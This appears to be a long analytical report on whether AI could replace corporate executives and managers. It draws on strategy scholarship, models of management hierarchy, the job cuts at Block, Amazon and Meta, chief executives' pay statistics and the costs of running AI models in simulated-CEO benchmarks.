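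Csaszar and colleagues consider AI especially powerful at the first level. They place Sam Walton's design for Walmart and Steve Jobs's for the Macintosh at the fourth, and regard this kind of work as still distinctly human. But they don't assume that AI has to reach the higher levels to be useful. Fred Jelinek, who ran IBM's speech recognition laboratory, reputedly joked that the system improved every time he fired a linguist. Software learned to recognise speech from data and scores, without a linguist's theory of language, and it might learn to choose good strategies without a theory of business.

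Felin restated his case in a debate among seven scholars, *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), and offered two new pieces of evidence. One comes from Ranke-4B, a family of language models that researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on text from before a cut-off date, such as 1913. Felin says these models summarise the dominant beliefs of their time and can't reason beyond them. The models are a good test of his argument, but they are very small by today's standards, so their failure is weak evidence about the best current models.

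The other is a study by Bonelli (2025) of venture capitalists who adopted machine learning tools to help choose investments. The investors put more money into start-ups that resembled past successes, and became better at picking companies that followed familiar patterns. They also became less likely to back the unusual companies that turned into rare, enormous successes. This is evidence of the bias Felin describes, but the tools in the study compared companies with historical examples. A system that can argue for an unusual plan might not share the bias.

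One of Felin's opponents in the debate, Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, points out that the Wright brothers built on thirty years of aviation research and failure. He thinks most innovation recombines existing knowledge, which AI can do faster and on a larger scale than people. He accepts that language models lack true causal reasoning, but says executives rarely use it either and mostly rely on rules of thumb and incomplete information. Lakhani therefore wants to compare AI with real experts, who make many mistakes. In a German study he cites, experienced dentists missed about 49% of cavities and had a false-positive rate of about 31%.

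Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan adds that people, too, learn only from the past. He imagines executives relying on a larger system than a chatbot, in which one AI agent proposes a plan, another attacks it, and others simulate how competitors and customers would react. Chess programs beat people by combining rough estimates of how good positions are with an enormous search, and Csaszar thinks a strategy system could do something similar with millions of possible business models.

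Felin's answer to this, the best part of his case, is that a system that recombines ideas still needs some way to tell which combinations are worth examining, because the number of possible combinations is astronomical and nearly all are useless. A rough evaluation works in chess because programs can play millions of games to learn which positions tend to win. A strategy system would need a comparable way to learn which business models tend to work, but firms can't start a million businesses to find out.

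Human theorists have the same difficulty, however. Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of flight "opportunistically", because the apparent delusion turned out to be true. Many other inventors held their theories as firmly as the Wright brothers did and built machines that failed. If one contrarian plan in fifty is right, a firm that backs all fifty needs that one success to cover the cost of them all. To do better, it has to recognise the good plan in advance. Felin and Holweg show that some people held the right belief against the evidence, but not that executives can reliably tell such beliefs from ordinary mistakes.

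The broadest version of their claim is also out of date. They wrote in 2024 that a language model cannot solve new problems, but AI systems have since proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, though, whereas Walton could only find out whether his design worked by opening shops. It now seems more reasonable to doubt AI's ability to pick the right new idea when there is no quick test than its ability to have new ideas.

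### Outcomes that nobody can list

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. With risk, "the distribution of the outcome in a group of instances is known" (quoted in the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Redefining uncertainty in our unpredictable world*, 2026). An insurer can't tell which houses will burn down next year, but it knows roughly how many will out of every 100,000. Uncertainty arises when a situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. Knight argued that because firms can insure against risks, owners earn profit by bearing the uncertainty that nobody will insure. His book has influenced theories of entrepreneurship for more than a century, according to Townsend, Hunt and Rady's *Chance, probability, and uncertainty at the edge of human reasoning*.

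Sometimes people can't even list the possible outcomes. In 2004, a firm planning a factory for car satellite navigation devices could have allowed for a recession or a cheaper rival, but it probably wouldn't have allowed for free directions on a kind of phone that wasn't yet on sale.

An omission like this can ruin an otherwise careful calculation, because the average gain depends on every possible outcome. Suppose the merger with an estimated average gain of $12 million also carries a 10% chance of a $200 million loss from an event nobody has thought of. The true average is then 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 200, a loss of $9.2 million. The firm can't correct its estimate, because it doesn't know the probability of the event or the size of the loss.

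More data help with risk because they enlarge the group of instances, but they don't create a group where none exists. Management scholars disagree about how far AI changes this. Townsend, Hunt and colleagues (2025) pose the question in their title, *Are the Futures Computable?*, and a published commentary by Ramoglou, Schaefer and colleagues (2024) is titled *Artificial intelligence forces us to rethink Knightian uncertainty*. Catalini and colleagues expect the human advantage here to shrink because they think AI systems that can simulate physics and cause and effect will find good policies in entirely new environments. However, a simulator can produce surprising combinations only of the things it contains. In 2004, someone or something would have had to add smartphones to a simulator of the satellite navigation market.

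The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a related problem in arguing against central planning. He thought a planner couldn't run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is "knowledge of the kind which by its nature cannot enter into statistics". Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* quotes this line and takes it to mean that even an all-powerful language model could not handle such knowledge. In a firm, such knowledge includes a foreman's sense that a machine is about to fail, or a saleswoman's impression that a loyal customer has started talking to a competitor.

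The reply to both Knight and Hayek is that human executives face the same limits. No chief executive in 2004 had a complete list of possible outcomes either. Hayek's argument favours people on the spot over people at the centre, such as a chief executive. In a large firm, the chief executive will learn of the foreman's hunch, if at all, through a summary written by someone else.

AI may even reduce Hayek's problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, model how AI changes who should make decisions. They argue that AI can turn local knowledge that people could not previously write down or hand over into a form others can use, and let one decision-maker process far more information. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, describes their set-up as an organisation with a headquarters and local "entrepreneurs". Once headquarters can get the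 local knowledge and coordinate everyone, it has less reason to leave decisions to the people on the spot. If this is right, AI makes the centre of a firm more powerful, whether a person or a machine occupies it. But this depends on staff sharing what they know. Catalini and colleagues describe a "Codifier's Curse", in which experts who record their knowledge are training their own replacements, so staff who understand this may withhold some of it.

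Firms can guard against Knightian uncertainty without listing everything that might go wrong. They can build a factory in stages, borrow less than the bank offers, or choose a building they could sell to someone else. These precautions are simple enough for an AI to follow, so this kind of uncertainty may give human executives less of an advantage than their defenders suppose.

One remaining difference is that human executives have varied blind spots, which affects the whole economy more than any single firm. If ten firms face an unforeseeable change, a few may be well placed by luck or stubbornness. Ten copies of one AI are more likely to be wrong together. Using several different systems may not help much. Hill cites a study by Kohli (2026) in which nine leading language models, acting as judges, together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

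### Too few results to learn from

Suppose an executive makes the right choice on major decisions 55% of the time, when a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Over many large investments, this edge could be worth a lot of money, but it would take a very long time to detect.

Statisticians usually set two standards for a test like this. The first, 5% significance, means that someone who is only guessing should appear to differ from a coin at most one time in twenty. The second, 80% power, means that the test should detect a real edge four times out of five. The number of decisions needed is then

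*n* = [(1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780.

The 1.96 and the 0.84 correspond to the two standards. The square roots measure how much the result of a single decision varies by chance, and the denominator is the edge. Because the formula squares the whole fraction, halving the edge roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed. At ten major decisions a year, making 780 would take 78 years.

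| True success rate | Decisions needed to tell it from 50% | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 | 78 |
| 60% | About 190 | 19 |
| 70% | About 47 | 5 |

We could therefore detect exceptional judgement within a few years, but moderately good judgement might take a lifetime to detect. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they hold only if every decision clearly succeeds or fails, the results arrive at once, and one result doesn't affect another. A decision about a factory with a ten-year horizon meets none of these conditions. Comparing an AI with a human executive takes longer still, because nobody knows the executive's success rate either. If the true rates were 55% and 50%, each would have to make about 1,560 decisions to show the difference reliably.

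This is a serious obstacle to training AI. A system learning chess can play millions of games and learn from the clear result of each one. In his contribution to the debate published by Chatterji and colleagues, Csaszar calls the lack of an equivalent signal the main bottleneck for AI in strategy. If a factory fails in year seven, training yields one bad result and little indication of which of a hundred earlier choices caused it. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, writes in the same debate that developers can adjust a model for a particular kind of decision if they have examples with known right answers. Such examples may exist for marketing campaigns, but she says it isn't clear what they would look like for a big decision that depends on doing something new.

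Csaszar wants researchers to build substitutes for long-run results. AI systems could forecast how share prices will react to strategic announcements, or how new products will sell. Experts could compare AI plans with human ones without waiting for the outcome, and other tests could measure how much risk a system tends to take or how well it reasons about cause and effect. These tests would provide many more scores, but none measures the long-run result itself. Share prices react within hours to what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about a ten-year project. A system trained on the reactions of investors or expert judges may become very good at writing plans that impress them. Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge this danger, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

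Scarce feedback weakens the case for human judgement just as much. An executive who makes ten major decisions a year for thirty years makes 300. If she is right 55% of the time, the usual test would detect her skill in only about 41% of such careers. If 1,000 executives each made ten decisions by tossing a coin, about 55 would get at least eight right by luck, and they might well get the best jobs. Anyone who credits an executive's good strategic judgement to long experience needs to explain how she learned it from so few results. She may have learned from smaller decisions, other firms' histories or the advice of older colleagues, but AI can learn from written versions of all of these.

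AI also has an advantage over any executive, because its judgement can be tested on decisions from many firms. A hundred firms using the same system could together make 1,000 major decisions in a year, enough to detect a 55% success rate once the results came in. But those decisions would not be independent, since one recession could cause many of them to fail. If the results in each group of 100 decisions had a correlation of only 0.05, the test would need more than 4,600 decisions, nearly six times as many as if they were independent. Widely used software could still make that many decisions, which would be impossible for one person.

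A common reply to the whole argument is that AI agents can now finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago. Researchers usually measure a task's length by the time it would take a skilled person. If this progress continues, AI may be able to complete even very long projects. Going from one working day to ten working years takes between eleven and twelve doublings, or less than six years at an assumed rate of one doubling every six months.

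But the length of a task is different from the horizon of a decision. Deciding whether to build the factory might take an executive forty hours, and the next ten years mostly reveal whether the decision was right. An AI could complete all forty hours of analysis coherently and still be wrong about demand in year seven. Success at longer tasks does show that AI can stick to a plan, notice its own mistakes and recover from them, which matters for running a firm because many decisions build on one another. But it is much weaker evidence of whether the plan was good, especially if the tasks used to measure progress have answers that someone can check.

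The optimists' best hope is that skill carries over from work that people can check to work that they can't. Boards already assume this when they promote someone who has run a division well. The assumption may be less safe for AI. Hullman writes that a language model's knowledge doesn't always transfer between related tasks as a person's would, and that a model can define a concept accurately but fail to apply it. Newer models have surpassed the ones behind those findings, and the problem may be shrinking, but strategic decisions take so long to show results that it would be hard to tell.

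It is also unclear whether firms will wait for proof. Csaszar and colleagues expect them to delegate to AI first where they can measure performance often, limit the damage from mistakes and say clearly what they want. They cite the precedent of share trading, where competition quickly led firms to hand decisions to machines once an accepted measure showed that the machines did better.

Catalini and colleagues are more worried. In their model, the cost of having AI do a task falls much faster than the cost of having people check the result, partly because some results take so long to arrive. Firms then have an incentive to use AI for work that nobody can afford to check, because the savings arrive before the mistakes appear. An owner who let an AI choose the factory would see a lower salary bill in the first year, but might not see the losses from a bad choice until the seventh.

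## The case that AI removes managers but not top decision-makers

In 1958 the management scholars Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published a forecast called *Management in the 1980's* in the *Harvard Business Review*. They expected computers and mathematical methods, which they called "information technology", to take planning away from middle managers, much as industrial engineers had taken it away from factory workers. A small group at the top would do more of the planning and innovating. Many middle management jobs would become more routine and lose pay and status, while a few would move up. The organisation chart would change from a pyramid to something more like a football balanced on a church bell.

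Some people who run technology companies now expect something similar from AI. Jourdan quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying that "management is like the easiest thing to do with AI". Brin had used AI to summarise internal messages, assign follow-up work and spot a quiet engineer whom others had overlooked for promotion, none of which sets Google's direction. On this view, AI can take over the coordination work of collecting information, passing it on and tracking who does what. The few people who choose the firm's direction keep their jobs, and with fewer layers below them they can direct a larger firm.

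The 1958 forecast was at best half right. Many large American firms removed layers of management in the 1980s and 1990s, but the total number of managers kept growing. Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini, who study bureaucracy, calculated that the number of managers and administrators in the United States more than doubled between 1983 and the late 2010s, while employment in other occupations grew by 44%. Computers made coordination easier, and firms may have responded by coordinating more.

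### How many people one manager can supervise

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a simple model of why firms have managers. In the model, workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to someone who knows more. This keeps the most knowledgeable people away from routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, described his job this way in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023), which quotes Sloan, adds AI to Garicano's model.

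Suppose each worker meets one problem a day and solves a share *F* of them alone. A team of *n* workers then passes up *n*(1 − *F*) problems a day. If each takes a share *h* of the manager's day, the manager has no time left when *h* × *n* × (1 − *F*) = 1. The span of control, the number of people one manager can supervise, is therefore

*n* = 1 / (*h*(1 − *F*)).

If a problem takes a tenth of a manager's day and workers solve 80% of problems alone, a manager's span is 1 / (0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If AI helps workers solve 90% alone, the span doubles to 100, because each worker needs help half as often. In a firm with 10,000 workers, where managers at every level have the same span, the larger span changes the whole hierarchy.

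| Share of problems workers solve alone | Span of control | Managers directly above the workers | Managers between them and the chief executive | Chief executives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 200 | 4 | 1 |
| 90% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 200 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

From the first row to the last, AI removes three quarters of the managers and one of the two layers between the chief executive and the workers, but the chief executive remains. Real managers have much smaller teams than those in the table, partly because they also hire, train, plan and do some of the work themselves.

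The result depends on which problems AI solves. In the first row, 10,000 problems arrive each day and managers deal with 2,000 of them. Suppose AI takes over 5,000 problems that workers could already solve. The firm then needs only 5,000 workers, but they still pass up 2,000 problems, so it still needs 200 managers, and the span falls from 50 workers per manager to 25. AI reduces middle management only if it solves problems that used to reach a manager, or if it helps managers deal with each one faster. In a more elaborate model from *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), the best span can first shrink and only later widen as AI improves at workers' tasks. In some cases the managers eventually disappear, leaving a single layer of workers who need no help.

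The table also holds the size of the firm fixed. If cheaper coordination lets the firm grow to 20,000 workers, a span of 100 again requires 200 managers directly above them. That would repeat what happened in the computer age, when firms became flatter and the total number of managers rose.

### When AI can do the manager's job as well

In Garicano's model, people do all the work. Ide and Talamàs let firms rent AI agents, which can act as workers or help workers with problems they can't solve. All the agents have the same knowledge, so they can solve the same share of problems. There are more agents than people could supervise.

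If AI can solve roughly the same problems as today's workers, it takes over routine work cheaply, and some former workers become managers who handle the problems it can't solve. This is the opposite of what Leavitt and Whisler forecast. If AI can instead solve roughly the same problems as today's managers, it takes over much of the work of helping others, and the less knowledgeable managers move down into routine work. The remaining managers have larger teams. In this model, therefore, middle management shrinks only once AI is fairly advanced.

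The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases. Suppose someone can solve every problem and spends a tenth of a day on each. If AI solves 80% of problems, she can supervise 50 agents and raise the output of each by 0.2 units a day, adding 10 in total. If AI solves 99%, she can supervise 1,000 agents and raise the output of each by 0.01, again adding 10. She helps each agent less often but can supervise more of them, and the two effects cancel out exactly.

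This stops abruptly when AI can solve every problem. There are then no problems left to pass up to her, so she is worth no more than one more agent, and the claim that AI will spare the people at the top fails. Ide and Talamàs discuss this case only in an appendix and a footnote, where they say that the most knowledgeable people necessarily lose.

The claim can fail earlier for someone who cannot solve every problem. A person who can solve 95% of problems adds 7.5 units a day when AI solves 80%, and 5 when it solves 90%. Once AI solves 95%, she adds nothing by supervising it. In this model, top executives are protected by their ability to solve problems AI cannot, and being better than their own staff does not protect them once AI is better than they are.

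Ide and Talamàs rank all knowledge on a single scale, so anyone above AI can solve everything that AI can. Real executives and AI systems are good at different things. *The Turing Valley* (2024) allows for this and gives a condition for putting a person above the machines. In a version where each problem takes up all of the person's time, it is worth doing only if

Pr(human succeeds | AI fails) > Pr(human succeeds).

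An executive should take on the problems that AI gets wrong only if she does better on them than on problems in general. Suppose she is right about 60% of decisions. If AI mostly fails at calming angry suppliers, and she succeeds at that 80% of the time, she should take those cases. But if AI mostly fails at forecasting demand ten years ahead, she may be right only 40% of the time, and would do better to spend her time elsewhere. This weakens the view that people keep strategy because it is hard for AI, since slow feedback and unforeseeable outcomes make it hard for people too.

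The results also depend on AI being able to work alone. Ide and Talamàs find that if AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable workers gain most, because they get expert help without having to compete with AI for jobs. The most knowledgeable people earn less than they would if AI could work alone, because it competes with them as an adviser without doing any of their routine work. An executive who wants more reach should therefore prefer AI that can do the work itself to AI that only advises.

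AI may not replace middle managers first. Banerjee and colleagues show that, roughly, replacing people saves more money the higher up they are, but is also less feasible. Middle managers are the most exposed only if the added savings outweigh the lower feasibility up to their level, but not above it. If replacing a chief executive were nearly as feasible as replacing a department head, the larger salary would make the top job more attractive to automate. They also find that AI makes a firm flatter only if it can remove a layer without raising the firm's costs, including the cost of errors.

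### Decisions that still need a person

Even if AI did all the routine coordination, managers would still have to make some decisions about their teams' work. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026) works out how far these decisions limit the span of control. In its example, AI drafts a newsroom's routine briefs, but an editor must decide whether to run a contested story. Farach works at Microsoft, but the paper gives only his own views.

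In his model each subordinate takes up a share *c* of the manager's time, so the span is 1/*c*. AI reduces this share according to

*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*) / (1 + γ*K*),

where *c*₀ is the share without AI, *K* is the amount of coordinating AI the firm has, and γ is how well it works. The last term, routine coordination, shrinks towards zero as *K* grows. But *f* stays. It is the time per subordinate that goes on consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can cheaply try out first. However much AI the firm buys, the span can't exceed 1/*f*.

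With some of Farach's illustrative values (*c*₀ = 0.3, γ = 1 and *f* = 0.06), the difference soon becomes large.

| Amount of AI (*K*) | Span if some decisions need a person (*f* = 0.06) | Span if none do (*f* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | 37 |
| 100 | 16 | 337 |
| Ever larger | Approaches 17 | Grows without limit |

On these numbers, a firm with 10,000 workers would go from about 4,300 managers to about 640, and hundreds of those would still be middle managers. A manager who needs half as much time for each of these decisions could lead a team twice as large, so some managers would oversee more people while others lost their jobs.

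Farach shows that a task which takes a fixed amount of a manager's time cannot by itself limit how many people the manager can oversee. The limit comes from decisions that multiply with the number of people, such as whom to promote or which customer deserves an exception, and these do not set a firm's direction. Deciding on a second factory does, but it may take a chief executive no longer in a firm with ten thousand employees than in one with a hundred. Farach's model is therefore better support for keeping some middle managers than for keeping the people at the top.

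Nobody has measured *f*, as Farach stresses. He points to a benchmark by Pan and colleagues (2026), which tests whether AI models can choose the better path at a turning point in a software or research project. The models were right 62.3% of the time when the deciding evidence was already available, but only 21% of the time when it would emerge only after much more work. This is consistent with some decisions being hard to automate. However, the benchmark doesn't include results for people who don't yet know the outcome. Extra training also raised one model's accuracy on software decisions by 17.9 percentage points, so the floor could be lower in a few years. It could also fall if firms find cheap ways to try out alternatives, as a newsroom can already do with ten versions of a headline.

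### Directors, agents and checkers

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to take on a structure they call an "AI Sandwich". The directors at the top turn vague aims into precise instructions and watch for AI agents drifting away from them. The agents in the middle do the work. Below them, a small group of experts looks for hidden mistakes and accepts liability for the result.

Such a firm is limited by how much work its people can check, which depends on their experience, their time and the quality of their tools. Suppose agents make 10,000 decisions a day and an expert can check 100. Checking everything would take 100 experts, and a firm with only five would leave 9,500 decisions a day unchecked.

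Checking other people's work is already a large part of a middle manager's job. A firm that dismisses managers because AI can pass on information may therefore also lose the people who noticed mistakes, and have to hire some of them back under another title. The sandwich is a forecast from theory, and Catalini and colleagues have no data on how many firms are moving towards it. But it includes a job in the middle of the firm that remains when coordination becomes cheap.

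Catalini and colleagues also describe a "missing junior loop". People become expert by doing routine work for years, so a firm that automates the routine work stops producing experts. They are mainly concerned about a shortage of checkers, but the same shortage could affect directors. Many chief executives ran a department and then a division before they ran the firm. If AI replaces the people in those posts, today's executives may keep their jobs but have no obvious successors. Catalini and colleagues suggest rotating juniors through supervised checking and having them study past failures. That might produce good auditors, but it seems less likely to teach anyone to choose a firm's direction and persuade a thousand people to follow it.

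### Block's reorganisation

The payments company Block has gone furthest in putting these ideas into practice. In February 2026 it cut about 4,000 jobs, around 40% of its workforce, according to Savvy Monk's *Block Fired 4,000 People and Called It a Bet on AI*. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that day that "we're not making this decision because we're in trouble". Gross profit in the previous quarter had risen 24% from a year earlier, to $2.87 billion.

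Dorsey gave his reasons a few weeks later in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, an essay he wrote with the investor Roelof Botha. It traces the company hierarchy back to the Roman army, which coordinated thousands of men over long distances, with poor communications, by nesting small units inside larger ones and keeping a consistent span of control at every level. Dorsey and Botha think that companies still use layers of managers mainly to move information, and that AI can now do this faster. Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) also attributes the job cuts to a chain of command that slowed information down.

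In Sequoia's podcast *Jack Dorsey*, the two men describe a company where an AI "intelligence layer" replaces the management hierarchy and there are only three kinds of job. Some people build things, some take responsibility for a particular problem or result, and "player-coaches" build things while helping others to develop. Fortune writes that Dorsey expects middle management to disappear completely. The player-coach role suggests a less drastic change, because looking after people remains part of somebody's job. Jourdan's ratings also suggest this, because the AI systems put coaching and developing a team, which is management rather than strategy, among the tasks least open to automation.

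The plan leaves Dorsey in charge, with fewer people between him and the staff. He and Botha are not neutral judges of it. Botha co-wrote the case for the reorganisation and also leads the board's independent oversight of Dorsey, since he is Block's lead independent director, according to People Matters' *Block co-founder Jack Dorsey envisions AI replacing middle management in future workplace*.

By August, Dorsey was saying that Block developed and shipped products faster with nearly half its staff gone, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). This is some evidence that the company could do without many of the people it dismissed, but much weaker evidence that AI replaced them. For instance, if Block went from 10,000 people to 6,000 and gross profit stayed at $2.87 billion a quarter, gross profit per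 person would rise from $287,000 to $478,000 even if nobody used AI.

Block had also hired very fast, growing from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later. Even after the cuts, it was larger than before the pandemic. Dorsey conceded that it had over-hired, which he blamed on having built its two main businesses, Square and Cash App, as separate companies. Merging the two structures would make many managers redundant with or without AI. Since Block cut so many kinds of staff at once, an outsider can't tell how much of any gain in speed came from having fewer managers.

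### Amazon, Meta and the wider figures

Amazon began cutting managers before AI agents could do much coordinating. In September 2024 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told each major division to raise its ratio of non-managers to managers by at least 15% within about six months. If the number of non-managers stayed the same, that would mean at least 13% fewer managers. When Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, it mentioned both reducing layers and how much change AI was bringing. Jassy then told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". He attributed them to culture, saying fast growth had left the company with too many people and layers.

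Meta cut jobs even earlier, dismissing 11,000 people in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Mark Zuckerberg said he had wrongly expected the pandemic's surge in online activity to last. In March 2023 he announced that Meta would remove several layers of management and ask many managers to go back to doing individual work. AI can't have been the main cause of either decision. Rising interest rates and falling share prices had made investors much less patient with large payrolls.

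Teams have grown in the wider economy too. Gallup found that the average American manager's team grew from 10.9 people in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025, though a minority of managers with very large teams pull the average up. With an increase of that size, a firm would need about 10% fewer managers for the same staff. But AI can't be the only cause. Gusto, a payroll company, found that managers at small businesses had nearly six staff each by 2025, up from just over three in 2019, and for much of that period firms had no AI that could stand in for a manager.

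A better test is to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Farach cites two studies that do something like this. In a sample of more than 3,100 American public companies, Ewens and Giroud (2025) found that firms reduced their management layers after adopting AI. Babina and colleagues (2023) found that firms investing in AI became flatter, with smaller shares of mid-level and senior employees. Given its date, the second study must mostly concern older kinds of machine learning, and its finding on senior staff is some evidence against the idea that only the middle shrinks. Firms that adopt AI may also be the ones already planning to reorganise. Still, these studies are better evidence that AI flattens firms than chief executives' accounts of their own job cuts.

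Firms can also cut managers because of AI even if it doesn't do the managers' work. Technology companies have been restructuring partly to justify their AI spending, according to *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending* (Rogelberg, 2026). A firm that has committed billions to computing has to find savings somewhere, and managers are an obvious place to look. Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, told Rogelberg's magazine that organisational structures were heading for "a new frontier", with AI agents beginning to appear on company charts. Their inclusion on a chart doesn't show whether they do the work that managers used to do.

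There is less evidence on whether the people at the top gain. Ide and Talamàs cite Berger and colleagues (2024), who found that after ChatGPT's release, employers advertised fewer office jobs that require little knowledge and more that require a lot, including executive positions. If AI were already replacing executives, we would expect fewer advertisements for them. But we can't tell from an advertisement how many decisions an executive will make and how many they will only approve.

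## What executives cost and what an AI substitute would cost

Chief executives earn far more than the managers below them, so replacing one could save a firm more than replacing any other employee. But a chief executive's pay is small relative to a large firm's revenue, and an AI substitute would also cost money.

### What chief executives earn

The median chief executive in the S&P 500 received $17.7 million in 2025, up 5.9% from the year before, according to *2026 Equilar* (Batish, 2026), a yearly study by the pay-data firm Equilar and the Associated Press. The study covers 337 chief executives who had led their companies for at least two years. At the median company, the chief executive earned 200 times as much as the median employee. *CEO Pay Trends* (Chen and Yu, 2026) reports a median of $16.9 million and a ratio of 219 for the 500 largest American public companies by revenue.

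Labour organisations report larger gaps. The AFL-CIO, America's largest federation of unions, puts average CEO pay at $22.8 million and the ratio at 312, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Including Elon Musk, average S&P 500 CEO pay explodes*. The Economic Policy Institute's *CEO pay surged in 2025* reports an average of $27.9 million at the 350 largest firms and a ratio of 325. Fortune (2026) cites a lower figure, a median of $4.75 million, from the research firm C-Suite Comp, whose data cover about 3,700 public companies of all sizes.

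| Source | Firms | Measure | Pay in 2025 ($ million) | Multiple of a worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batish | S&P 500 | Median | 17.7 | 200 |
| Chen and Yu | 500 largest by revenue | Median | 16.9 | 219 |
| AFL-CIO, in Canadian HR Reporter | S&P 500 | Average | 22.8 | 312 |
| Economic Policy Institute | 350 largest by sales | Average | 27.9 | 325 |
| C-Suite Comp, in Fortune | About 3,700 public companies | Median | 4.75 | 99 |

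Much of the disagreement is about method. A few very large pay packages can raise an average substantially but barely change a median. The AFL-CIO's average of $22.8 million excludes Elon Musk's award from Tesla, the most extreme case. With Musk included, the average is $340.1 million, about fifteen times as high.

Estimates of executive pay also depend on when researchers value shares. Equilar values them when the company grants them, whereas the Economic Policy Institute's main measure counts what executives collect. The institute calculated both for 2024 and got an average of $17.0 million at grant and $23.0 million on collection. The institute also compares chief executives with non-supervisory workers in their industries, while Equilar compares them with each company's median employee.

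The medians are the better guide to the cost of replacing a typical large-company chief executive, but most people with the title earn far less. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Top Executives* gives a median wage of $213,990 for American chief executives, a group that includes finance chiefs, mayors and school superintendents as well as the heads of companies. A tenth of them earn less than $75,700.

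### Why pay in shares is a different kind of cost

The average chief executive in the Economic Policy Institute's 2024 sample collected $23.0 million. Shares and share options accounted for $18.2 million of that, salary for $1.3 million, and bonuses and other cash incentives for about $3.5 million. About a fifth of the total was cash from the firm.

A share award reaches the owners mainly as dilution, meaning that each of them ends up with a smaller slice of the company. Suppose a company has one billion shares worth $50 each, and it gives its chief executive $10.9 million of new shares, the median award in the S&P 500. It has to issue 218,000 of them. The existing owners now hold 99.98% of the company instead of all of it, and each share is worth about one cent less. Someone who owned 1% has lost roughly $109,000, even though no money has left the company's bank account. (If the company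 buys back shares to keep the total constant, it does spend cash.)

The owners would still gain by not issuing those shares. But replacing the chief executive with AI would free much less cash than the headline pay suggests, and the AI supplier would presumably want to be paid in cash.

Share awards also tend to cost owners more when the company does well. If the share price doubles before an executive receives the shares, the owners give up twice the value the company reported. If the executive misses the award's targets, the owners may give up nothing. By contrast, owners have to pay an AI supplier whether or not the strategy worked.

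### Most of the wage bill is lower down

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 11.1 million managers in the United States in May 2025, excluding the self-employed. Chief executives receive a small share of total wages, calculated by multiplying the number of people in each group by their average wage.

| Group | People | Average wage | Total wages ($ billion) |
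|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 204,350 | $269,630 | 55 |
| General and operations managers | 3,503,020 | $134,940 | 473 |
| All other managers | 7,425,330 | About $146,700 | 1,089 |
| All managers | 11,132,700 | $145,260 | 1,617 |

Chief executives receive about 3.4% of managers' wages. If firms cut the wage bill for everyone else in the table by 3.5%, they would save as much as by getting rid of every chief executive in the country.

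These figures understate pay at the top because the survey omits many bonuses and benefits. A generous correction is to add all the pay of the 3,700 public-company chief executives in C-Suite Comp's data. Excluding Musk, they averaged $8.96 million, or about $33 billion altogether. Adding this raises the chief executives' total to $88 billion, still only about 5% of the enlarged total.

Not all of the remaining 95% could be saved, and much of it has nothing to do with coordination. The official category includes people who run funeral homes and nursery schools, and many managers spend part of their time on work that somebody would still have to do. But if the third group of forecasters is right that AI mainly removes middle managers, the cuts would fall where most of the money is spent.

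### What the models charge

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per million tokens that their newest models read and $50 per million that the models wrote, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Rereading text that a model has recently processed and stored costs $1 per million tokens for OpenAI's Astra and $0.25 for Anthropic's Fable.

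Models with the same price per token can cost different amounts to use, because some need more tokens to reach an answer. In one set of tests that eWeek cites, a completed task cost $3.76 with Fable and $1.67 with Astra. Another tester, using coding tasks, found that Astra cost about 75% more. A firm therefore can't work out the cost of an AI executive from the price list alone.

Simulation gives a very low estimate of what an AI substitute would cost. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had AI models run a simulated software company for 500 days, setting prices, advertising budgets and research spending. Each model's best run cost $265 in model fees for Claude Fable 5, $153 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $348 for Claude Opus 4.8. At Fable's rate, running the company for a year would cost $194.

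*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a second simulation, gives a similar figure. Eight companies compete in one market, again for 500 days. Models ran the company in 376 of the 424 company runs and used about 8.25 billion tokens, an average of about 22 million per run. The other 48 runs followed fixed rules or did nothing. GPT-6 Astra read 478 million tokens and wrote 31 million over 47 runs, which comes to $134 a run at September's prices with no discount for stored text.

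This is too low, because Yan and colleagues counted only successful decisions with complete records, which covered about 70% of Astra's decision periods. If the missing periods cost the same on average, a run cost about $190. The discount for stored text would reduce this, perhaps by more than half.

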